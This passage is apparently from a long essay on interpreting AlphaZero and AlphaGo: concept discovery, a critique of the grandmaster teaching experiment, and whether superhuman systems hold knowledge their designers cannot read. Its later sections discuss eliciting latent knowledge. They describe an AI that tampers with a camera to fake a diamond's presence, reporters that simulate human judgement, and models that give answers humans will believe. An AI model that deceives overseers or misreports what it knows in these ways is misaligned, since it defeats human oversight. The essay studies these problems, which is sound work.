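Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, and layer 23 belongs to the policy output. AlphaZero's games had a higher rank than human games in both layers, by about 5% in layer 19 and 3% in layer 23. The team treats this as evidence that machine-only knowledge exists, and for the same reason looked for new concepts in those layers.

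The figures for layer 19 mean that AlphaZero's games must use at least 412 independent directions (8,269 minus 7,857) that the human games don't, however much the two sets of directions overlap. But these directions aren't necessarily chess concepts, because AlphaZero might reach unusual arrangements of pieces that activate the network in unusual ways but that people could learn nothing about chess from.

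Schut and colleagues answer that more varied positions should also raise the rank of the input, and AlphaZero's input rank was slightly lower than the human games'. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the input ranks may have hit a ceiling. The twelve piece grids for a single board contain 768 numbers, but 32 of these are always zero because pawns can never stand on the first or last row. Both samples have input ranks very close to the remaining 736. Once every piece has appeared on nearly every square in some game, the input rank can hardly rise further, even if one sample has much stranger combinations of pieces than the other.

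The comparison also needs a baseline, because two separate samples of human games would differ somewhat in rank as well. If they differed by several hundred, the difference of 412 would be uninteresting. The computed rank also depends on the cut-off below which a direction counts as absent. The rank comparison was a sensible reason for the team to search layers 19 and 23, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero contains chess knowledge that people lack.

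### Dropping what a weaker network can't learn

The first filter tested whether another program could learn each concept, as the team's definition of a concept required. For each vector, the team collected prototype positions, in which AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher on the vector than a rejected line at every step. The team then split these positions at random into a training set and a test set.

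The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that had already learned chess but not the concept. The team chose the latest checkpoint whose top-ranked move matched the final network's in less than 20% of the test positions. The team attributes the loss of 97.6% of its candidate concepts to this requirement.

Training then moved the student's move probabilities $\pi_s$ towards the teacher's, $\pi_t$, on the training positions:

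$$\text{loss}(\pi_s) = \sum_{x_i \in X_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x_i),\, \pi_s(x_i)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when student and teacher agree completely.

Copying a much stronger player is likely to improve a student whatever the positions are, so the team trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. In the published example, the student was the checkpoint from step 16,000. Training on a concept's prototypes improved its results on other prototypes of that concept much more than training on random positions did. The student hadn't seen these test positions before, so memorising the answers can't explain the improvement. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it matched the teacher as often as AlphaZero would have after 10,000 to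 250,000 steps of self-play.

The students that learned from prototypes also improved more on random positions. Prototypes seem to be good general teaching material, perhaps because a clear plan in a position is more instructive than a typical move. This is useful for improving at chess, but it makes the improvement harder to attribute to one specific idea.

### Dropping what human games already contain

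The second filter was for novelty. The team took the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games and calculated the main directions in which each set varies. It then tried to rebuild each concept vector $v$ from the first $k$ directions of each set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u^{h}_i \Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u^{a}_i \Big\rVert^2$$

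The directions $u^{h}_i$ come from human games and the directions $u^{a}_i$ from AlphaZero's. If the human directions leave an error of 0.8 and AlphaZero's leave 0.7, the score is 0.1, which means the concept fits AlphaZero's games slightly better. The researchers used the same number of directions from each set, because AlphaZero's set is larger and would otherwise have an advantage. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried.

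The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty filter may be too easy to pass. The team extracted its vectors from positions in AlphaZero's games, so those games would probably account for the vectors better than human games would, even if the ideas were ordinary. A fair control would be to extract vectors from human games in the same way and score them. If most of those vectors fitted human games better, the score would reflect where a vector came from, and a positive score would be weak evidence that the idea is new to players.

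The filter also measures human knowledge only indirectly. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's activations, because the team ran the human games through AlphaZero's network. The human set therefore records how AlphaZero represents the positions grandmasters reached, not what the grandmasters were thinking or which plans they saw and decided not to play. A well-known idea that opponents usually prevent would be rare in human games, so it could look new.

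Schut and colleagues chose this measure because they thought asking people to judge novelty would be worse. Any complicated chess concept is related to a general one, such as sacrificing material or exploiting a long-term weakness, so a description in words will make it sound familiar even if the way it applies to a particular position is new. Their method also doesn't produce a description. These difficulties make novelty hard to judge, but they don't show that comparing activations judges it well.

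### Four grandmasters, before and after

The published scores are anonymous, but the preprint's acknowledgements name the four players: Vladimir Kramnik, whose reading of AlphaZero's early games was described above; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world blitz champion; and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024.

Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players had the same set. The experiment had three phases:

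1. **Baseline.** The players spent two hours looking for the best continuation in the first set of puzzles.
2. **Study.** They spent an hour on the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines shown.
3. **Test.** They spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

The players worked at home and wrote down their reasoning. They never saw names or descriptions of the concepts, or labels showing which puzzles belonged together. The team compared this to ordinary chess training, in which a student solves a series of puzzles on a theme. The players' task was harder, since a student usually knows the theme.

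An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as an error. The counts for the individual players come from the journal version, and the bottom row adds them up:

| Player | Baseline | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
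| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gave player 4's test score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version gives the score out of 15 puzzles but still lists the improvement as 6 percentage points, so one of these figures is probably left over from an earlier version.

By concept, scores rose for 8 of the 13, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. A standard error that small doesn't fit the breakdown. The most even way to get 8 rises, 2 falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles is for five concepts to rise by two puzzles, three to rise by one and two to fall by one. Even then the standard error across the 13 concepts would be about 0.32. (The square of a standard error a little larger than that would be 0.12, which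 might be where the number came from.)

With a standard error of 0.32, a gain this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. A cruder test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives less support. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about one time in nine. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the seven standard errors that the published figures imply.

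### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

The team describes one of the concepts in detail. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster played 9. Be3, which puts a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero played 9. Bg5. In AlphaZero's line, Black drives the bishop away with 9… h6, and it goes to e3. Each side has used one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's line is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

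That pawn matters a few moves later. Black castles, the two sides exchange on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves a knight to g4, which lets a bishop take the queen. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, which are conventionally worth three points less. But the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, so White stands better. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

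Provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is a standard idea, as the team says, and so is sacrificing a queen. But queen sacrifices usually lead to checkmate or win material back quickly, whereas here White just keeps developing pieces. It is hard to see on move 9 that one small pawn move will make such a sacrifice work on move 13.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White plays a quiet queen move, 21. Qd2, and in one line advances a pawn to b4 five moves later, directly in front of White's own king. Black's queen captures the pawn with check, the king moves into the corner, and White gradually opens the position and gains the advantage. The grandmaster missed this one too in the baseline phase, but afterwards explained the queen move well, pointing out that it stops a knight from reaching e4 and prepares the advance to b4, which the player called "not natural".

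Schut and colleagues suggest that these two puzzles both use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit a great deal of good chess, and they concede that it may not capture the concept fully and that the common element may not be clear.

They also tried to characterise the concept by linking its vector to those of known concepts in a graph. It had a positive link to White's space in one direction and a negative link in the other. The team interpreted the positive link as a sign that the plan gains space, and the negative link as a sign that gaining space is easier when White starts with little. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a link of either sign can be made to fit, so the graph does little to test them.

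The grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles on this concept to solving 2 of 4. The team presents this as evidence that people can learn it, but there are too few puzzles to show that for one concept. A player who learned nothing and had a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would go from none to at least two about one time in twelve. With 13 concepts in the experiment, one such result would be unsurprising.

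The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The player found AlphaZero's pawn move 33. g4 in the baseline phase, before any teaching, but missed 18. a4, another pawn move for the same concept, in the later test. The team mentions overthinking as a possible cause, and a player who has just spent an hour on strange computer moves could easily reject a simple one. But the second puzzle may also have been harder, or the two may have had nothing in common that a person could notice. Overthinking could explain almost any failure after teaching, so it is a weak explanation without evidence from the player's notes.

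### What else could have raised the scores

The players may have learned something more general than the 13 concepts. By the end of the study phase, each had seen a dozen or more puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong and AlphaZero chose a slow or strange one. A strong player could reasonably expect the next set to be similar and look harder at moves they would normally dismiss. This would raise the scores even if nobody had learned any particular concept.

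Schut and colleagues discuss this possibility in the journal version. They reply that players at this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, so such priming should affect them less than weaker players, though the size of the effect is unclear. This is reasonable, but elite players are also unusually quick to recognise what kind of puzzle someone has set them. The grandmasters also had room to improve in this way, because they had missed three quarters of the moves in the baseline phase.

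A control would show more clearly than argument whether the grandmasters learned specific concepts or made a general adjustment to AlphaZero's style. The team had a control for its student networks, some of which trained on random AlphaZero positions, but none for the grandmasters. A second group of players could have studied other AlphaZero puzzles for an hour and then taken the same test. Even with only four players, the team could have taught each player half of their assigned concepts and tested them on the full set. Learning specific concepts should raise scores mostly on the half they studied, while a general adjustment should raise scores on both halves.

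Differences in difficulty between the baseline and test puzzles are a smaller worry, because the team assigned puzzles to the two phases at random. With four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could still be easier by chance, but much of this should even out over 13 concepts.

The scoring rule has another problem, because matching AlphaZero isn't quite the same as playing better chess. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, so its move is usually a good guide, and the team only compared lines that differed clearly. But AlphaZero plays as if its opponent will always find the best reply, while Schut and colleagues point out that people also consider an opponent's limited skill, time and energy. A grandmaster who attacks with the rook instead of regrouping with Qc1 may have seen the quiet plan and thought the attack more likely to succeed against a human. Some baseline errors could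 therefore reflect different aims rather than missing knowledge.

Requiring correct reasoning as well as the correct move makes lucky guesses less of a problem. But someone has to judge the reasoning, and a marker who knew which answers were written after teaching could grade them more generously.

The players' comments are the best evidence that AlphaZero's ideas were unfamiliar to them. They called some of the moves "clever" and "something new", and one player described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These players have studied chess for most of their lives, often with strong programs. But a player can find a move hard to spot and still know the concept behind it. The lines in this study are long enough that players could often miss moves based on concepts they know.

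The experiment therefore supports fairly well the modest claim that AlphaZero finds plans top players miss, and that the players find more of these plans after an hour with examples. It gives weaker support to the claim that the players learned concepts only AlphaZero had. A plan could be unusual only in how it combines known ideas. The team counts this as machine-only knowledge, but many chess players would call it a deep plan. Schut and colleagues similarly propose that people have fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely and gives less weight to material.

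### Attempts to take the method further

Outsiders can't repeat the whole study without access to AlphaZero, and the team withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. But the team published all the puzzles from the human experiment, so another group could give them to new players and add the missing control. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published such a replication.

The closest follow-up is Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, which studies Leela Chess Zero. Instead of solving for one vector at a time, he trained a single dictionary of features on good and bad lines from many positions. Part of the dictionary represents what the good and bad lines share, and the rest is meant to represent what distinguishes them. The features he shows look like ordinary chess ideas. One responds to safe squares for the king and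 another to threats by a rook, and he selected both by hand as good illustrations.

Poupart then trained a probe to tell from the features whether a position came from a good line or a rejected one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of good lines it found with the share of its picks that were right, was between 0.54 and 0.58. Guessing would give about 0.5 if half the positions came from each kind of line. The features therefore carried little general information about what makes a line good. This doesn't contradict the AlphaZero study, whose method allows a different reason for each choice. It does show that separating two lines in one position is much easier than finding a feature that separates good lines from bad ones across many positions. Poupart didn't test whether people could learn from the features.

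Other proposals concern the teaching. The grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask what would happen if they played something else, so Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Been Kim, a member of that team, goes further with Hewitt and other colleagues in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). They imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that tutors a player in conversation. It would work out what the player already understands, introduce an invented term such as "super_chess_37" for a new concept, and design puzzles that gradually get harder.

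Such a tutor would remove one weakness of the grandmaster experiment, in which the players had to guess what the puzzles had in common. But the results would be harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that every conversation would go differently, making it difficult to run controlled comparisons or tell which part of the teaching had worked. Their chess tutor is hypothetical, and they report no experiments with it.

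All of these methods look for machine knowledge that people can learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) builds on the division between $M$ and $H$ to define alien concepts, which are machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. It conjectures that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour.

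The AlphaZero study can't test that conjecture because it discarded any vector that failed the teaching filter, and a person might still be unable to learn a concept that another copy of AlphaZero can. The share of vectors that the filter removed, 97.6%, also isn't an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is alien. Many of those vectors probably represented familiar chess ideas or accidental differences between two lines, and the study doesn't separate these from concepts that were too hard to teach.

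## The argument that superhuman systems hold knowledge their designers cannot read off

The studies of AlphaGo and AlphaZero supply evidence for a broader argument about AI systems that outperform people. The argument has four premises:

1. The system plays better than any human.
2. The weights of its network hold part of that advantage.
3. Its designers can inspect every weight and still can't state what the weights hold.
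4. Later methods have recovered only concepts that researchers named in advance, or a few that survived heavy filtering.

If all four premises are true, the system holds knowledge that its designers can't read off, and they can't say how much. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on what counts as knowledge and on whether "can't" means that the designers never could read it off or only that they haven't yet.

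### Exceptions to superhuman play

The programs outplay everyone in ordinary games. Even Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap to win his 2026 match against KataGo. But people who know how to set up ring-shaped groups can beat KataGo, so the claim that these programs are better than any human has exceptions.

After Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo in one game, DeepMind's team struggled to find out why. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), lead researcher David Silver cancelled the next day's activities to investigate, but the team found no bugs. If the code worked as intended, AlphaGo's mistake came from what its networks had learned or from the limits of its search, neither of which can be found by reading the code.

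These exceptions suggest that the knowledge people haven't yet read from the weights includes mistakes as well as good judgement, but they don't weaken the argument that it exists. Wang and colleagues discovered KataGo's trouble with rings of stones by training an opponent to beat it, and only looked inside the network afterwards.

### Strength with and without search

AlphaGo Zero's network plays strong Go without search, which suggests that its weights hold knowledge of the game and that the program doesn't win only by looking further ahead than people do. Silver and colleagues tested the network alone by having it always play the move with the highest prior. It had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. At that rating, it should win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan (3,144) and about 2% against AlphaGo Lee (3,739).

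No human played in that tournament. Lee's one win in five games would put his rating at roughly 3,500, about 240 points below AlphaGo Lee, so he would probably have beaten the network alone. This estimate is very rough, because five games are a tiny sample and the ratings come from games at five seconds a move.

Sarah Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, also concludes that pattern recognition alone didn't make the first AlphaGo superhuman. She gives results against Pachi, an open-source program that used tree search without deep learning. AlphaGo's policy network, which didn't look ahead, won 11% of its games against Pachi when it had only imitated humans, and 85% after self-play. But Pachi rarely beat the strongest amateurs or professionals, so neither its kind of search nor AlphaGo's policy network was superhuman alone.

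Silver and colleagues also trained four networks with different designs on the same self-play games and combined each one with the same search, AlphaGo Zero's. Using residual blocks instead of AlphaGo Lee's design raised the rating by more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks raised it by about 600 more. Part of the gain from merging came from speed, since running one network takes less time than running two. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that what the network learns greatly affects the full program's strength.

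Later chess networks can also find many good moves without search. Leela's network solved almost nine in ten of the general puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues gave it. This doesn't show how well it would play a whole game, because most positions lack the clear solution that a puzzle has.

In a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang says he has always found it mysterious that a ten-layer network can stand in for such a deep search. During self-play training, the policy network learns to match the search, which explains how the search's results get into the weights but not how so few layers can hold them. Some of what the weights hold may therefore be the results of calculation with no general principle behind them.

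In its match against AlphaZero, Stockfish largely made up for a weaker evaluation function with a much faster search. People could read that evaluation function, and the result still corresponds to a difference of only about 100 Elo points. A program's playing strength is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge its network holds that people have not read.

### Whether good play is knowledge

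Philosophers distinguish knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A grandmaster may prefer White's position at a glance and be right nearly every time, yet have no better explanation than that it looks good. AlphaZero's skill is this kind of know-how. It outputs moves and evaluations, but no explanation of why a piece belongs on a particular square.

AlphaZero's weights clearly hold knowledge as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) define it in their study of the system, which is information that helps with a task. A sceptic could insist on a stricter definition under which only statements count, so that the network has no knowledge to read off, but that definition would also exclude a grandmaster's judgement.

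The failures on ring-shaped groups are a more serious objection. KataGo's developer suspects that the network uses a counting rule that is almost always right in natural games, so the rule helps it win and meets the looser definition. But most people would say that someone who counts the same liberties four times doesn't know how to count liberties, however often the answer is right.

The argument needs only the looser definition of knowledge. Designers have as much reason to want to read off a flawed rule as a correct one, since either can decide a game. But the looser definition makes the conclusion less remarkable, because the same conclusion then applies to people. Nobody can read Magnus Carlsen's chess knowledge off his neurons, so we learn about it by watching him play and asking him questions. AlphaZero can't answer questions, but researchers can record all its activations and change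 any of them, which nobody can do with Carlsen's neurons.

### "Not yet" and "not possible"

The residual blocks of AlphaZero's chess network contain about 22 million weights, and reading them one by one would not teach anyone chess. Deep Blue also had many patterns, roughly 8,000, but an engineer could look up what each one meant.

Silver and colleagues published a list of what AlphaGo Zero had learned, including openings, endgames, capturing races, initiative and influence. They recognised these from its games, not from its weights. They also showed corner sequences that professionals hadn't known. In *AI Finds A Way*, Silver describes how the program came to discard some human sequences in favour of its own. Anyone can copy such a sequence from the diagram, but the diagram doesn't show why the network prefers it.

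There is some reason to think that designers could eventually read this knowledge from the weights. McGrath and colleagues published their probing study of AlphaZero in 2021, and in 2024 Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela, whose weights were already public. DeepMind has never released AlphaZero's weights, so few people have been able to study them.

The weights and architecture describe the network completely, and a person with enough time could calculate its evaluation of any position by hand, so the claim that the network is impossible to read is, strictly speaking, false. It is still unknown whether any description short enough for a person to learn would account for most of the network's strength.

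Tables of solved chess endgames suggest that some chess knowledge might have no short explanation. A computer builds such a table by working backwards from checkmate until it has the best move for every position with only a few pieces. Programmers can read every entry and understand exactly where it came from. But some of the wins take hundreds of moves, and strong players can't find a plan in long stretches of them. The table may have no short explanation because it is a very large number of separate facts.

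AlphaZero's network might contain both general mechanisms such as look-ahead, which probably have fairly short descriptions, and millions of small judgements about particular arrangements of pieces, which might not. So the third premise is well supported as a claim about the present, but nobody has shown that it will stay true.

### What the recovered concepts leave out

The fourth premise slightly understates what researchers have achieved. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to name concepts in advance. Probes have also been more successful than the word "only" implies. They recovered many human concepts from a network that had never seen a human game, and there was no guarantee that they would.

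A probe can find only concepts that people have already defined. Finding them doesn't show how many other concepts AlphaZero has learned, so researchers can't calculate what share of its knowledge they have recovered.

One way to estimate how much knowledge remains unrecovered would be to build an evaluation function from the recovered concepts alone and combine it with AlphaZero's search. If the resulting program played almost as well as AlphaZero, the recovered concepts would account for most of the network's contribution. A large gap in playing strength would give a rough measure of what was missing. Both programs would have to search the same number of positions, because otherwise extra calculation could make up for missing knowledge, as it partly did for Stockfish.

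Schut and colleagues suggest that people may need new language to describe machine knowledge. The conversational tutor that Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025 would coin such terms. This would address the dependence on existing labels, because each concept would be found before it was named. But a new term could still be empty. It would have to help people predict the network's choices in unstudied positions, and do so better than an existing phrase such as "long-term sacrifice".

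### Unexplained moves and moves nobody can check

The phrase "knowledge their designers cannot read off" can refer to several different problems, and board games provide examples of only some of them:

| Problem | What people lack | In AlphaGo and AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable weight | The meaning of a number in the network | Almost every weight |
| Unexplained move | A reason for the move | Move 37, when AlphaGo played it |
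| Uncheckable move | A way to tell whether the move is good | Rare, because games produce results |
| Unreported knowledge | A true answer to a question, although the network has the information | Doesn't arise, because the programs don't answer questions |

A single game's result is weak evidence about any one move because it depends on every move in the game. But people can play many games from the position after the move, or analyse it with an independent program. They later used KataGo to analyse AlphaGo's move 37, and found that it was sound without needing to understand how AlphaGo chose it.

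A decision that people can't check is more worrying when they also can't get a true answer from the system that made it. AlphaGo's unexplained moves aren't examples of this problem, though they are sometimes a vivid way to introduce it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of getting true answers from a system that has information people lack. Its example is an AI that controls a vault containing a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

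Some sequences of actions tamper with the camera so it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video correctly, the network must represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second output, called the reporter, that uses the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

Suppose researchers attach a reporter to AlphaZero's network and train it to answer the question "Is White's king safe?" Club players supply the correct answers for 10,000 positions simple enough for them to judge. Training could produce either a *direct translator*, which converts what the network has computed about the king into an answer, or a *human simulator*, which predicts the answer a club player would give on seeing the board.

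Suppose the players get 9,900 positions right and 100 wrong, and that the network's own assessment is right in all of them:

| Positions | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 that the players judged correctly | Matches the players | Matches the players |
| 100 that the players misjudged | Doesn't match | Matches |
| Score in training | 99% | 100% |
| A new position with an attack too deep for club players to see | "Not safe" | "Safe" |

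If the players had made no mistakes, both reporters would have scored 100%, and the training data would have favoured neither. With mistakes in the data, training favours the human simulator. Either way, a high score on positions that people can judge doesn't show that the reporter will be right about positions they can't judge.

The direct translator also works only if the network's concepts can be translated into human ones. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the network and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The human has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault". The network might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. It is easy to convert between the two in this case, but AlphaZero's activations may not relate so simply to "king safety".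 Christiano and colleagues call the general problem ontology identification, and treat it as a crucial part of eliciting latent knowledge.

Other researchers have proposed ways to make training favour the direct translator. One proposal in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* relies on the fact that a human simulator's answers depend only on what people can see. If two situations look the same on camera, it gives the same answer to both, while a direct translator may not. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to changes in the network's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider possible, then answers as if that one were real. Its answers vary as much as required but don't depend on which situation is actually real.

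This proposal doesn't apply to chess, because the player sees the whole board. The same position with the same recent moves always produces the same activations, so there are no hidden differences for the reporter to respond to. Club players misjudge the king's safety because they can't calculate far enough, whereas the people watching the vault lack information, so chess tests only part of the problem.

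AlphaZero's value network is already something like a reporter with better training data for one question, which is who will win. It learns from the results of self-play games, which don't depend on human judgement of the position, so training doesn't reward it for imitating that judgement. Questions like "Is the king safe?" have no equivalent source of labels.

The probing studies also contain a small encouraging sign. In positions where White could capture Black's queen, the probe that McGrath and colleagues trained on Stockfish's total score seemed closer to the truth than Stockfish was. The probe behaved like a direct translator, even though it would have scored better by reproducing Stockfish's mistakes, probably because a linear probe is too simple to reproduce them. A more powerful reporter might have learned the mistakes too, and the evidence covers only 12 positions.

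*ELCK might require nontrivial scalable alignment progress* proposes a research challenge called "Eliciting Latent Chess Knowledge", which is to get a system to automatically explain the themes of a chess position in terms people understand. The post notes that this might not require solving the problem of unreliable human judges, since plenty of excellent chess analysis is available online for training. It describes harder versions of the challenge as more promising, and still much easier than the full problem.

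Researchers could create the difficulty deliberately by training the reporter only on weak players' answers. They could then test it on positions that those players misjudge, using strong programs and grandmasters to establish the right answers. If the reporter repeated the weak players' mistakes, that would show it was a human simulator. This check is possible only because the researchers know more than the players who supplied the training answers.

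### Whether people can learn what the networks know

Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero's knowledge extends beyond what humans know but that humans can still grasp it, and they cite the grandmasters' improvement as evidence. Probes also found human concepts in AlphaZero, including material, mobility and king safety, although it learned from no human games. Other networks may likewise represent the world using concepts that people recognise.

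In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) treats AlphaGo's move 37 as a sign that AI was ready to help with scientific problems. Such help doesn't require anyone to understand the network, as long as people can test what it produces.

Much of the evidence that people can extract knowledge from these systems comes from cases where success was likely. Researchers probed for human concepts because they already had definitions of them, and Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters only concepts that another network had learned. Neither result is strong evidence about whatever knowledge these methods missed.

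The experience of Go players is also less encouraging than the grandmaster study, since years of access to a superhuman program haven't been enough for people to absorb most of its skill. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), writing as a competitive player who regularly practises with AI, disputes the conclusion of Shin and colleagues that professionals now play better and argues that their data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. That seems too strong for the opening, where two studies measured clear gains, but it is more plausible for the rest of the game, since the earlier of those studies found no improvement after move 50.

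Christiano and colleagues make the best-developed pessimistic argument, although they don't think the problem is hopeless. They look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a reporter could become a human simulator, but not how often this would happen. In 2021 they were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards a solution, or at least towards understanding clearly why the problem is hard.

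The tutor that Kim and colleagues imagine could have the same problem. If developers trained it to give explanations that students found satisfying, it might learn to give simple, familiar ones whether or not they matched the network's calculations. In chess, researchers could catch this by checking whether students improved on new puzzles.

### What carries over to language models

Language models such as ChatGPT are also neural networks, with far more weights than AlphaZero. Chris Maddison, a member of the original AlphaGo team, says in VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* that today's models differ from AlphaGo in some ways but that the core technology hasn't changed. Language models therefore have the same problem of unreadable weights. Researchers study them with probes and sparse autoencoders too, and must account for the same confounders and use the same controls.

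The evidence about human concepts applies less well to language models, which learn first from text that people wrote and so are more like the original AlphaGo than AlphaZero. Finding a human concept inside a language model is much less surprising, because imitation can explain it.

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can answer questions, but their answers may not report what they know. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that people usually investigate what a model knows through some form of asking it, which may not recover information that people lack. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a model that has learned to give whatever answer a human is most likely to believe. If asked whether it is completely honest, it says yes, as an honest model would, so the question can't distinguish between them.

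AlphaGo's method also depends on features of games that most other tasks lack. Dean explains that Go has a single reward at the end and exact rules that a program can use to plan. Varoquaux adds that learning from millions of attempts requires rapid experiments, which are possible in a computer game but not in many real problems. He is more hopeful about mathematics, which he calls another intellectual game.

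The gains outside games have been useful but much smaller than AlphaGo's advance in Go. Dean lists improvements of about 4% in video compression at YouTube and in allocating memory on chips, both from MuZero, a successor that learned to plan without being given the rules. Programs specialised for problems such as chip layout and sorting brought improvements of 5% to 30%.

Several of these programs produced output that people could check without understanding the network. An engineer can test and time a sorting routine, and a mathematician can verify a new method for multiplying matrices. A language model's advice on a government policy may have no comparable test, or the policy's results may take years to appear. People then have to judge the advice by the reasons the model gives, and a model trained on human approval may have learned to give reasons people find convincing.
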